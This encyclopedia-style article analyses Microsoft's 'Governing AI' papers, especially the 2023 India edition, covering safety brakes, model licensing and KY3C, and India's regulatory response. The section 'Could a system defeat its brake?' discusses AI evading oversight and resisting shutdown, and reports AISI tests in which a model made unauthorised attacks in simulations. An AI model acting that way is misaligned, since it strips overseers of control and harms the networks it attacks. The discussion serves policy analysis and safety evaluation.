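# Microsoft's country editions of "Governing AI", including the 2023 Blueprint for India

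## The five-point plan of May 2023 and the papers made from it

Microsoft's country editions are a family of policy papers on the regulation of artificial intelligence, covering six jurisdictions. All of them descend from one original, the global paper, which Microsoft published on 25 May 2023 as *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). A week earlier Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the US Congress to license the most advanced AI models. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and ran its models, endorsed that request and set it inside a five-point plan for governments. Over the following year it took its proposals abroad:

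- European Union, 29 June 2023: *AI in Europe: Meeting the opportunity across the EU*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the chapter on governance. Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, restated all five points on the day he spoke in Brussels.
- India, 23 August 2023: *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India*. In the foreword, Smith (2023), in *India's AI Opportunity*, presented the May plan "in the context of India".
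- Japan, 5 October 2023: *Governing AI: A Blueprint for Japan*, with a foreword that Microsoft also posted as *Advancing AI governance in Japan* (2023).
- Canada, 29 November 2023: *Meeting the opportunity and governing AI in Canada*, which Microsoft launched with the post *AI in Canada* (2023).
- United Kingdom, February 2024: *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the UK*. Microsoft (2024) lists the launch among its British news posts for that month.
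- South Korea, April to May 2024: Microsoft's *New Digital Order* (2024). The English text dates from April. Cho (2024), in *New Digital Order*, released the foreword on 13 May, shortly before the AI safety summit in Seoul.

Microsoft kept the five headings in its papers for India and Japan and included a five-point chapter in the British paper. It arranged the Korean paper around South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights.

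"Governing AI" asks governments to do five things: build on existing AI safety frameworks, require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, write law that follows the technical structure of AI services, promote transparency and access for researchers, and form partnerships with companies. Nearly all the new law it proposes is in the second and third points.

### Building on the NIST framework

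Microsoft began with work the US government had already done. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organisations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. Microsoft promised the White House that it would apply the framework to all its AI services, starting that summer. It also promised that experts from outside the product team would attack each high-risk system before release, a practice called red teaming.

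Microsoft wanted the US government to issue an executive order. Companies selling AI to federal agencies for decisions about people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services would have to attest that they followed the NIST framework, and a new programme office could set the minimum standard. Purchasing rules would thus give a voluntary framework some force without a new statute, though not much, because each vendor would vouch for itself.

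### Safety brakes

The second point is modeled on the elevator brake. At the World's Fair in New York in 1854, Elisha Otis cut the cable that held his elevator above a crowd, and a brake caught the car. Microsoft argued that the public accepted elevators, trains and school buses once engineers had fitted them with brakes and lawmakers had required them. It said AI that controls power, water, traffic or emergency services needs a safety brake too, meaning a built-in way for people to slow, disengage or shut down the system.

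Microsoft proposed four steps, starting with the government defining which systems need a brake. US officials already recognise 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but most AI in those sectors is harmless office software, so Microsoft suggested limiting the class to systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm.

Next, the law would require brakes by design. The system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage when it behaves in unintended ways. The global paper is inconsistent about who carries this duty. Smith's foreword assigns it to the operators of a system, while the main text assigns it to the developers. The difference matters to a water company that buys its software from a vendor, because it affects whether the duty falls on the company or the vendor.

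Operators would then test and monitor the system where it is used, because a general test of the underlying model cannot show how it behaves inside a particular product. Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people stay in control at all times, which is a very demanding standard. It proposed close coordination between the operator, the datacenter company and the regulator, but no method of proof.

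The last step is to run these systems only on licensed infrastructure. To get a licence, a datacenter operator would have to build a separate way for people to stop the system in case the brake in the application failed.

### Different law for different layers

The third point is based on Microsoft's description of AI services as a technology stack of five layers. The bottom layer is the datacenter, with its clusters of specialised chips. The next layer is software that speeds up the building and running of models. The third is the trained model itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the fourth is the interfaces through which other programs send requests to the model. The top layer is the application that people use, such as ChatGPT. Microsoft proposed legal duties for applications, models and datacenters.

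At the applications layer, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when granting mortgages, whether or not it uses AI. Microsoft reasoned that people feel the effects of AI at this layer, and that often only the firm deploying a system can test for those effects. Agencies that approve drugs or aircraft would need AI specialists on staff more than new powers.

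Microsoft did want new law for the most powerful models. Developers scaling up these models had found abilities they had not predicted and could not observe in smaller versions, and they sometimes learned a model's limits only after a controlled release to users. Microsoft did not think society should rely on developers to restrain themselves. It therefore asked for a new regulator to license a small class of frontier systems, which it called highly capable AI models, and to leave the many less capable models alone.

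A licensing scheme needs a definition of the models it covers. The easy measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Microsoft considered a compute threshold usable but short-lived, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less calculation. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but researchers would first have to settle which abilities matter for safety and security and how to recognise them. Microsoft advised starting with compute and moving to capabilities "in short order". It proposed neither a compute figure nor a list of capabilities, so the global paper left unclear which models, besides those like GPT-4, would need a licence.

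The proposed conditions are more specific. A developer would:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the model's risks, looking in particular for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test it at length before release, with several checkpoints along the way;
- limit deployment according to the risk that remains;
- monitor the model after release, to confirm that the guardrails work and people keep control.

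Microsoft also wanted the regime to keep information flowing between developers and regulators, and to give countries a basis for cooperation. A purely national licence could be evaded, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can easily copy them across a border.

Microsoft thought that enforcement would have to extend to datacenters. Frontier models need enormous computing power and specialised chips, so datacenters are a practical place to check compliance. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would share intelligence about attacks with the developer and the regulator, help to enforce export rules, and keep the ability to apply safety brakes. It might also have to report any customer whose use of computing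 power looks like a large training run.

### KY3C, transparency and partnerships

That reporting duty comes from banking. To prevent money laundering, "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are, profile their risk and watch their transactions. Microsoft extended this to KY3C, for cloud, customer and content. The developer of a powerful model must know the cloud, which in practice means using a licensed datacenter. For sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with the customer must know who that customer is, though Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the data. Video or audio that an AI model has made or altered should be labeled so that the public can recognize it.

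Content labels belong to the fourth point, on transparency. Microsoft also promised an annual report on its own handling of AI and backed a public register of high-risk systems, citing Amsterdam's as an example. It supported a proposed US programme to give academics computing power, and wanted it extended to "like-minded" countries. Microsoft named Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union as candidates, but not India.

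The fifth point calls for joint projects and contains no legal proposal. Microsoft wanted projects to counter deepfakes, improve skills and promote sustainability. To show that such projects can work, it cited its own $450 million of aid to Ukraine and the Christchurch Call, a 2019 agreement between governments and technology companies to keep terrorist violence from spreading online.

### One system through all the layers

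The global paper repeatedly mentions the electricity grid, which shows how the duties would combine. Suppose a city's utility buys a system that forecasts demand and opens and closes switches on its own, and that the vendor built it on a highly capable model. The system needs a safety brake because it acts on a large network, directs physical equipment, works with little supervision and could black out a hospital. The utility's chatbot for billing questions doesn't need one.

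At the application layer, the utility must follow the existing rules on electrical safety and reliability, as it would with any other control software. The vendor builds in a brake, perhaps a monitor that detects switching outside set limits and hands control back to engineers, and the utility tests the brake on its own network. The model's developer is licensed, so it has told the regulator about the training run, assessed the model and let outsiders test it. The datacenter operator is also licensed and has its own way to cut the system off. Under KY3C, the developer confirms that the datacenter is licensed, and the company that sells to the utility verifies the buyer.

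If the vendor had used a small specialised model, the model licence would not be required. The brake and the licensed datacenter still would be, because Microsoft tied those requirements to what the system controls.

The elevator comparison is weaker than it looks because a stopped elevator is safe, while a grid that has just lost its controller still needs someone to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. The usefulness of a brake on such a system depends on the engineers and manual controls behind it. Microsoft praised the rules that put trained drivers in charge of school buses' emergency brakes, but none of its four steps requires a utility to keep people who could take over.

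### Could a system defeat its brake?

Microsoft itself raised the main objection, that an AI system more capable than people might override its brake, or predict its operators' responses and work around them. In reply, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, which had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and resist shutdown, and had concluded that neither was capable enough. Microsoft conceded that this held only for the models of 2023, and argued that continued testing and licensing would keep regulators ahead of later ones.

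By late 2026 the reassurance about capability no longer held. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's newest models could find their own way into a company network that had gone through a security review and had no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated security exercises, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

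AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and did not test brakes or power grids, so the results do not show that a deployed system would escape its brake. But nobody can now answer the objection by saying that frontier models lack the skill. If the brake is software on a network that the model can reach, its designers need another reason to trust it, such as a physical disconnect. Microsoft's second point of intervention, in the datacenter, could provide one if the operator isolates it from the system it has to stop. The case for testing models before deployment has also become stronger.

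### Microsoft's stake in licensing

Microsoft had a commercial interest in its own advice because it sells datacenter capacity. It had built the supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, using more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and it offered GPT-4 through its Azure cloud. A law confining frontier models and infrastructure control to licensed datacenters would steer business towards companies that could meet the conditions, and Microsoft would presumably have been among the first to qualify. It also offered to help governments set the threshold and define the licence requirements.

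Foo (2023), in *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate*, described Smith as courting regulators and repeating in Brussels the message he had delivered in Washington a month before. ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"* reported that Microsoft presented the plan in Britain with a promise to spend £2.5 billion on AI datacenters over three years.

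The global paper contains an answer to the suspicion. Microsoft wrote that a licensed facility need not belong to a giant cloud provider like itself. It said operators of critical infrastructure and model developers could build their own facilities and obtain licences for them, or rent from one of several vendors.

How much this is worth depends on the cost of qualifying, and Microsoft listed what the conditions should cover without saying how strict each should be. A national grid company might be able to qualify. A small municipal utility would probably find it cheaper to rent from a large cloud company, which would support the suspicion that licensing favors such companies. Still, the argument for licensing datacenters does not depend on who makes it. Frontier training needed scarce chips in very large buildings, so a regulator looking for somewhere to enforce the rules would also have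 chosen datacenters.

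## What Microsoft changed for India

Microsoft changed little of substance when it rewrote the global paper for India. It kept the regulatory proposals, removed most of the American material around them and added references to Indian laws and institutions. It also wrote a new passage on international certification and a third part about AI projects in India.

### The rules that stayed

The passages on safety brakes changed least. Microsoft repeated the four steps almost word for word in the India edition, along with the elevator story and the demand that human control be "provable". It again supported "the establishment of a new regulator" to license highly capable AI models. It kept the conditions for a model licence, the datacenter licences, KY3C and the public registry of high-risk systems, with Amsterdam's register still the example. It still gave no compute figure and no list of dangerous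 capabilities.

Compared with what Microsoft had published in May, many of the smaller edits simply take the United States out of a sentence:

| Subject | Global paper, May 2023 | India edition, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | "the U.S. Government could insert requirements" | "Governments could explore inserting requirements" |
| Safety standards so far | "self-imposed by the U.S. developers" | "self-imposed by the developers" |
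| Transparency promises | "three commitments to the White House" | "three commitments" |
| Public registry | "the United States could implement" | "one could implement" |
| What GPT-4 can imitate | "the style of Franklin Roosevelt" | "the style of a famous historical figure" |

In one passage, Microsoft replaced US regulators with Indian ones. In May it had written that the US Food and Drug Administration would need AI experts to evaluate clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need them to evaluate new aircraft. For India it substituted the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, whose name it got slightly wrong, and the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. The clinical trials example suits a country with a large drug industry, but the aircraft example fits less well because few manufacturers design civil aircraft in India.

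### A foreword without licensing

In his foreword to the global paper, Smith summarised the five points over about three pages and wrote that new rules for the most powerful models would be "best implemented by a new government agency". In the Indian foreword, he reduced the summary to the five headings and mentioned neither licences nor a new regulator.

Microsoft also posted this foreword on its blog. Its most contentious request, that India license AI models and datacenters, was left to the main text, so anyone who read only the post would have missed it. Microsoft gave no reason for the cut, but it may only have wanted room for the new material on India.

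The cut also settled two points that the global paper had left unclear. It removed the summary in which Smith made operators responsible for safety brakes, so the duty to build them falls only on developers, and an Indian water company could expect its software vendor to do it. The May foreword gave the duty to know the customer to whichever company dealt with the customer directly, but the India edition, like the main text of the global paper, mentions only the cloud operator.

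### What Microsoft cut and did not replace

Microsoft's India edition left out the proposal for a US executive order, which could not have applied there. It also left out the proposal's practical measures, asking India for neither vendor attestations nor an office to set the minimum standard and train purchasing officials. Microsoft did add another choice of standard, ISO/IEC 42001, a forthcoming international standard for managing AI. This suited India, which was already aligning its own draft standards with international ones. However, Microsoft no longer proposed who should decide what a vendor must show.

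The India edition also leaves out Microsoft's promise of independent red teaming for every high-risk system, although it describes how the company used red teams to test its Bing chatbot.

Microsoft cut the passage about the US authorities that decide which infrastructure is critical. The India edition names no Indian authority in their place and leaves "the government" to define which AI systems need safety brakes. Microsoft could have started from the work of the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, India's agency for protecting critical computer systems since 2014.

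Microsoft dropped the mortgage example from the India edition. It was the global paper's only concrete case of an existing law, the ban on discrimination in lending, applying to AI. Microsoft still argued that existing laws would cover most applications, but it gave no Indian case. India has no general statute against discrimination by private businesses, so readers could not assume that the American example applied there.

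Microsoft also replaced its passages on the Christchurch Call and its aid to Ukraine with a description of its work with NASSCOM, the main association of India's software industry, on a responsible AI toolkit and guidelines for generative AI. The guidelines identify likely harms and propose obligations for the companies involved. This work is useful, but it is an odd example of a public-private partnership because Microsoft mentioned no public partner.

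### Leftovers from the source text

Microsoft removed some American passages only in part. In May, it printed a photograph of the datacenter complex near Des Moines where OpenAI developed GPT-4. For the India edition, it cut the photograph and removed the location from the description of the supercomputer, but a later sentence still refers to "Microsoft's facilities in Iowa, described above".

The chapter on research has a similar fault. Microsoft deleted a sentence about what university research had done for the United States but kept the next one, which praises research at universities "across the country" and now appears to refer to India. Microsoft also kept a statement that it had announced new AI tools for nonprofits "last week", although that statement was by then three months old.

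The bibliography includes an article on the AI market in Indonesia, a customer story from Microsoft's African website and the US list of critical infrastructure sectors. The first two suggest that Microsoft assembled the paper partly from material for other markets. Elsewhere, a sentence about which models to regulate appears twice in a row, and one about the company's senior leadership breaks off and runs into the next.

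The India edition was edited to correct at least one error. The global paper mentioned "two focused commitments" on research access and then listed three, and the India edition has the right number. But the remaining mistakes suggest that nobody read the text carefully with India in mind.

### Indian laws and institutions

Microsoft placed most of its Indian references beside proposals it had already written. Under the first point it cited the 2018 AI strategy of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which had identified a shortage of skilled people, too little investment in research and a need for better data rules. It also cited a draft report from a MeitY committee on security, safety, law and ethics. That committee wanted to find out how existing laws apply to AI before deciding where India needed new ones, an approach close to Microsoft's position on applications.

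Under the third point, Microsoft mentioned the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament had passed that month, and the proposed Digital India Act. Microsoft expected the data protection law to affect how companies develop and use AI, but did not say how. It described the Digital India Act as an attempt at an "integrated regulatory framework for AI" with the strictest rules for the riskiest systems.

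India was considering a new technology law, an obvious opportunity for Microsoft to apply its five-point plan, because its licensing scheme needed a legal basis. Microsoft did not say whether the scheme belonged in that law, whether MeitY should run it, or how licensing a small class of models would fit with a general ranking of systems by risk. It followed its discussion of the two Indian laws with a sentence on Japan that praised a white paper on agile regulation.

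In the fourth point, Microsoft's May list of countries that might share the proposed US computing programme for academics did not include India. For India, Microsoft replaced the names with "academic institutions internationally". As evidence of Indian interest in such a resource, it cited the National Data Governance Framework Policy, which aims to create a large repository of Indian datasets. Researchers need data, but Microsoft's argument here was about the cost of computing, which a repository of datasets does not reduce.

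### Certified in one country, accepted in another

The foreword makes one new proposal. Smith called for a multilateral framework under which countries would recognize each other's safety certificates for AI systems. He cited the precedent of aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards, so an aircraft flying from Delhi to New York does not need to be refitted on the way.

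Smith thought India was well placed to promote the idea. In August 2023 the country held the G20 presidency and chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It also belonged to the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia. He expected many countries to look to India's example on regulation and hoped it would build support for responsible AI in the Global South.

Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country, and a government with few AI specialists could rely on the work of one with many. But in aviation, governments agreed on standards first. In 2023 there was no agreed standard for a safe AI model, and no American licence for India to recognise.

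India would also mostly have been recognizing foreign certificates rather than having its own recognized abroad, because the frontier models that Microsoft discussed, GPT-4 and Claude, are both American. An Indian regulator might reasonably choose that to save money, but it would have little say over the standards unless India helped to write them.

There is also a tension with Microsoft's own argument in the main text that the effects of AI "can vary markedly in different settings", and that often only the firm deploying a system can test for them. A finding that a model cannot help someone build a weapon should hold in Delhi as much as in Washington. But testing a legal or medical advice application in English gives little evidence of how it performs in Tamil. A workable agreement would have to distinguish between these two kinds of test, which Smith did not do.

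### Seven Indian projects

The third part of the India edition has no counterpart in the global paper. In it Microsoft described seven projects, nearly all of them built with its own software or cloud services:

- MyGov Saathi, a government chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19.
- A system for transcribing sign languages, from the research group AI4Bharat and Microsoft. The paper lists six, including American, Korean and Greek, but not Indian Sign Language.
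- Maps of vegetation in northeastern India, which the conservation group ATREE makes from satellite images.
- An app that advises farmers when to sow.
- Tech Saksham, a programme with the software company SAP that prepares young women for careers in technology.
- Jugalbandi, a chatbot that explains government programmes.
- A model from the nonprofit SEEDS that identifies houses at risk from cyclones and heatwaves.

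Microsoft wrote that Tech Saksham had reached nearly 75,000 students in its first year, after training 1,500 teachers who could each teach 50 women a year. That figure may be the programme's capacity rather than a count of students, since 1,500 times 50 is 75,000. None of the seven projects controls critical infrastructure, so the part describing them gives no Indian example of a system that would need a safety brake.

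**Jugalbandi**, a chatbot named after a duet in Indian classical music, works through WhatsApp. According to *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*, a Microsoft feature from the time of the launch, a villager can send it a spoken question in Hindi. One AI4Bharat model turns the speech into text and another translates it into English. An OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud finds the relevant programme and writes an answer, which the system translates back into Hindi and reads aloud. An 18-year-old student in the village of Biwan used it to find a scholarship and learn which documents she needed.

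In the India edition, published three months after the Jugalbandi chatbot's launch, Microsoft wrote that it had given "millions of Indians" better access to government services. Microsoft's own launch feature does not come close to supporting that claim. According to the feature, the chatbot was "still new" and covered 171 of about 20,000 government programmes, less than one percent. Volunteers were still evaluating it, and one of its developers acknowledged that the models made errors. The three million users mentioned in the feature were users of Mobile Vaani, an older telephone service that was considering adding the chatbot.

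Later accounts also fail to support the claim that Jugalbandi had helped millions of people. Gordon (2024), in *India’s population speaks over 100 languages*, reported that the chatbot still handled 10 of India's 22 official languages. About a year after the launch, Gupta and Banerjee's *AI, Justice, and the Ecosystem Approach* counted more than 7,000 users for their group's other legal tools but gave no figure for Jugalbandi. It said that organisations often lacked the resources to deploy such technology at scale. Smita Gupta co-leads OpenNyAI, the group behind the chatbot, and would have had every reason to report millions of users. ThePrint's *Haryana farmers’ AI Jugalbandi, Bengaluru’s Sarvam* recounts that a co-creator at a summit in Bengaluru still spoke of access for all Indians as coming "soon", and cited early tests with domestic workers. Millions of people could perhaps have reached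 the chatbot, since WhatsApp is so common in India, but the claim that it had helped that many is very probably wrong.

Microsoft also gave itself generous credit for Jugalbandi, calling it a collaboration between Microsoft and the Indian government. Rathi and Banerjee, in *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, attribute it to OpenNyAI. The government's language programme, Bhashini, supplied translation, and Microsoft supplied cloud services and helped fund AI4Bharat.

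Microsoft built a sowing app with the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT). In the India edition, Microsoft reported that more than 3,000 farmers took part in 2017 and that yields rose by 10 to 30 percent. Farmers needed only a phone that could receive text messages.

The project began with a smaller pilot in June 2016. ICRISAT's *New Sowing Application Increases Yield by 30%* reports that 175 groundnut farmers in Andhra Pradesh followed the advice and harvested 30 percent more. ICRISAT (2017) gave the same result in a January notice. Business Standard noted that the pilot covered only "a small area". According to a Microsoft feature that the India edition lists as a source, one farmer ignored the custom of sowing in early June and waited three weeks for the date in his text message.

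The paper's range is consistent with what the partners had reported before, but all of these figures come from the partners. It is also unclear how much of the gain was due to AI. The farmers in the pilot received ten messages, which covered fertiliser, manure, seed treatment, weeds and plant spacing as well as the sowing date. Good advice on those matters could raise yields without machine learning. Farmers who follow such advice may also be more diligent, or have better land, than those who do not.

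The results were six years old when Microsoft used them, and Microsoft offered none from later seasons. The wider lack of evidence about outcomes persisted. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) reports that Shalander Kumar, a research director at ICRISAT, called for agricultural projects to measure real-world outcomes, "not merely technology adoption".

### What an Indian regulator would still have had to work out

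Microsoft localised the plan more than it adapted it to India. The Jugalbandi chatbot is a good test of this because it runs on the kind of model that Microsoft wanted governments to license. If the chatbot wrongly told a farmer that his parents could not claim a pension, the mistake might have arisen in the speech recognition, the translation, the search for the right programme or the final answer, and different organisations supply these parts. Microsoft proposed enforcing existing law for applications, but it did not identify which Indian law would give the farmer a remedy or which organisation would owe it to him.

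The model layer would be harder still. The licensing scheme works best for a government with frontier developers and their datacenters on its own territory. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, for example. An Indian regulator could license datacenters in India that run such a model, and perhaps forbid its sale to Indian customers, but it could not inspect the datacenter where the model was trained. It would have to rely on American authorities or demand evidence from the developer as a condition of entering the Indian market. Microsoft discussed neither option beyond the general idea of mutual recognition.

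Safety brakes would be easier to enforce, because the power lines and water pumps are in India. But state governments run most of the country's water supply and own many of its electricity distributors, so they and the central government would have had to agree on who defines the dangerous systems, who inspects them and who pays.

India would also have had to decide whether licensing should come first. A new regulator would need specialists, who were scarce according to the strategy Microsoft cited, and drug, aviation and financial regulators would be competing for them. One could argue for regulating frontier models first, since a dangerous model can do harm in India wherever it was trained. One could equally argue that India should leave model testing to the countries where the developers are and focus on applications in Indian languages, which nobody else is likely to test well. Microsoft's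 text for India contains the first argument only in the general form the company had used in May, and omits the second.

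## How India responded and what its government did

When Microsoft published the India edition, the Indian government had not decided whether to regulate AI. MeitY had begun consulting on the Digital India Act in March 2023. In its slides for a Bengaluru meeting, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), it described the Information Technology Act as a law from "the early days of internet". According to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, the proposal for high-risk AI included quality testing, accountability for algorithms and assessments of threats and vulnerabilities.

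On 5 April, however, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Deccan Herald reported. Some Indian businesspeople wanted regulation, including Sridhar Vembu, who ran the software company Zoho. He had written to the government a few days earlier asking for it immediately, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

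Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, said India would pass no separate AI law, but the Digital India Act would have a chapter on emerging technologies that dealt with "high-risk AI" (MLex, *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2023). The government expected a first draft of the Act in the first week of June (Parul, *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation*, 2023).

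Before the India edition came out, Chandrasekhar also answered a question about Sam Altman's ideas on regulation. He called Altman a smart man but said of India that "we have our own views on how AI should have guardrails", Firstpost reported. He neither accepted nor rejected licences.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) went much further than the ministry. On 20 July, about a month before Microsoft's paper, TRAI's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) called for an independent statutory authority to cover AI in every sector, and for legally binding duties for high-risk uses. TRAI wanted the government to set up the authority immediately and proposed taking on the role itself, arguing that too many authorities would cause confusion.

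TRAI and Microsoft both wanted a regulator, but TRAI proposed to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. In its illustrative table, a chatbot is a low-risk use that must meet only the principle of transparency, while a system dealing with public health must meet all five principles. Microsoft wanted the model behind ChatGPT to require a licence because of its capabilities, regardless of how it was used. Timing may explain part of the difference, since TRAI had collected its written comments by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

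### Who commented on the India edition

Most of the press coverage repeated Microsoft's announcement. Telangana Today's *Brad Smith of Microsoft presents five-point blueprint for harnessing India’s AI potential* (2023) was a news agency report. Jose (2023) based *Microsoft Releases a Five-Point Blueprint For India’s AI Governance* on Smith's blog post, which did not mention licences. The Northlines also repeated Microsoft's proposals, but its report included the licensed datacenters and the call for new laws on models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM.

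Indian ministers seem to have said nothing in public about the paper. Chandrasekhar and Smith talked on stage at a US-India business forum in New Delhi the day after its release, but their subject was skills, and Udayavani's *India needs to export talents skilled in AI* (2023) reports no exchange about regulation. A few days later Smith argued in an interview that governments could not slow the technology, so safeguards and laws had to move faster (Udayavani's *Not possible to slow tech pace, answer is in safeguards* (2023)). The government has not officially endorsed the paper, but the ministers' silence does not amount to a rejection.

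The closest thing to support came from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. On 23 November 2023 it held a roundtable on AI governance with 25 people from business, think tanks and universities. The report of the meeting, *AI Governance in India* (Sharma 2023), mentions the India edition only once, in a list of existing initiatives. But it also says that a "stringent" version of KY3C could reduce some of the risks of AI, and it recommends a national agency to license "AI technology and service providers".

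KY3C is Microsoft's term, so the borrowing is clear in this case. But the support is less independent than it looks, because Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft was one of the six lead speakers. The report does not attribute opinions to individuals, so it is unclear whether anyone else present argued for licences.

The think tank's proposal was also broader than Microsoft's. Sharma's report recommends that "all AI developers should use services from licensed providers", which would include a student with a crop-disease app. The same list warns against rules that would harm developers with little money, and suggests that India may not need new laws. It's hard to see how India could make every developer use licensed providers without passing a new law or harming those with little money.

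A year later, Microsoft's call for laws on highly capable models had few visible supporters. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India that also drew on months of other discussions. They mentioned Microsoft's call in half a sentence, as one company's position. Google and several other companies wanted rules based on how people use AI. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone AI law. They also quoted a senior MeitY official who had said publicly that the government was looking at regulating applications instead of the technology.

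The lawyers disagreed over whether to apply existing law or pass a separate AI law. Most of the civil society representatives opposed a comprehensive law for now, though academics among them wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm. One activist was more worried about government use of AI, including facial recognition, and wanted a review of the government's purchasing rules.

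### Would licences favour the largest companies?

The main objection to licensing is that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't, so a licence protects the firms that already lead. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), an American commentary, calls licensing "impractical and anti-competitive" for this kind of reason. In India, people mostly made the point about regulation in general. Analytics India Magazine reported in April 2023 that experts feared bureaucracy would stifle young AI companies, and the Observer Research Foundation's roundtable wanted rules to concentrate on large conglomerates, but neither was criticising Microsoft's scheme.

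Sanyal and Lele reported in *India could lead global conversations around AI regulation* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, in New Delhi in June 2023, asked for audits, licences and safety tests before deployment. But he said OpenAI had asked for regulation only "on ourselves and people bigger", not on smaller companies (The Hindu). Microsoft's plan had the same limit, because it did not require licences for less capable models.

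The reply holds for most Indian developers. One start-up founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's competitive advantage lies in applications, and a company that builds an application on someone else's model would not need a model licence. Even the developers whom the state now supports work on a modest scale. By July 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.3 million hours of computing on graphics chips for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Together, those hours would run 10,000 chips, fewer than OpenAI had for GPT-4, for about 39 days. Newer chips do more in an hour, but a compute threshold set around the level of GPT-4 would probably have covered few of these projects, if any.

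Microsoft wanted to move quickly from a threshold based on compute to one based on capabilities. But if the regulator fixed the threshold at what GPT-4 could do in 2023, it would eventually cover cheap Indian models too, as algorithms improved. The regulator would have to keep raising the threshold, and Microsoft proposed no procedure for doing so.

A second gap is that an Indian start-up selling software to run a power grid would have to host it in a licensed datacenter even if the model was small, and the cost might well favour the big cloud companies.

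Licensing would matter most to the Indian companies trying to build large models of their own. The AI Now Institute quotes Chandrasekhar as saying in late 2023 that India was determined to have "our own sovereign AI" and that an ecosystem driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies was not enough. The government has since identified 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them for large language models. If one of these developers succeeded, it would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor to companies that already had theirs. This is a reason to publish the conditions early and keep the fees low. It isn't a decisive argument against licences, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it is built in India.

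Leaving AI unregulated can also favour large companies. One scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that saying regulation stifles innovation was a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits incumbents.

### The permission rule of March 2024

In March 2024 the government suddenly issued an advisory that resembled a licensing requirement. The advisory, which took effect immediately, directed companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, mainly models they had not tested enough. It also directed them to take steps against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. After sharp criticism, the government replaced the advisory with one that did not require permission.

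An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory was another agency's idea, not MeitY's. They describe MeitY as favouring a "light touch", while other parts of the government wanted more regulation.

The advisory required permission for models that were not ready, whereas Microsoft's licence was meant for very powerful models and had conditions that developers could read in advance. A small company's first model may be badly tested without being powerful, so the rule threatened some developers whom Microsoft's scheme would have left alone. Still, India's first experience of requiring permission was an abrupt order that the government soon had to withdraw, which can't have helped the case for licences.

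### From voluntary guidelines to a promised law

The Digital India Act, the most obvious law for putting Microsoft's licensing scheme into effect, has not been passed. In an undated headline on the government's Digital India website, Chandrasekhar said the draft was ready and would be out soon. But Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, noted that the government had still not circulated a draft, only the 2023 presentation. Singh (2025) reported in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* that the act was stalled in December 2025.

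Vaishnaw said in December 2024 that he was open to an AI law but that it would need a "lot of consensus" (The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024)). The government chose to start with guidelines. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November, set out principles, recommendations, an action plan and practical advice for industry and regulators. The law firm JSA (2025) describes a permanent group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a committee of experts to advise it. The guidelines encourage companies to audit their algorithms and certify themselves.

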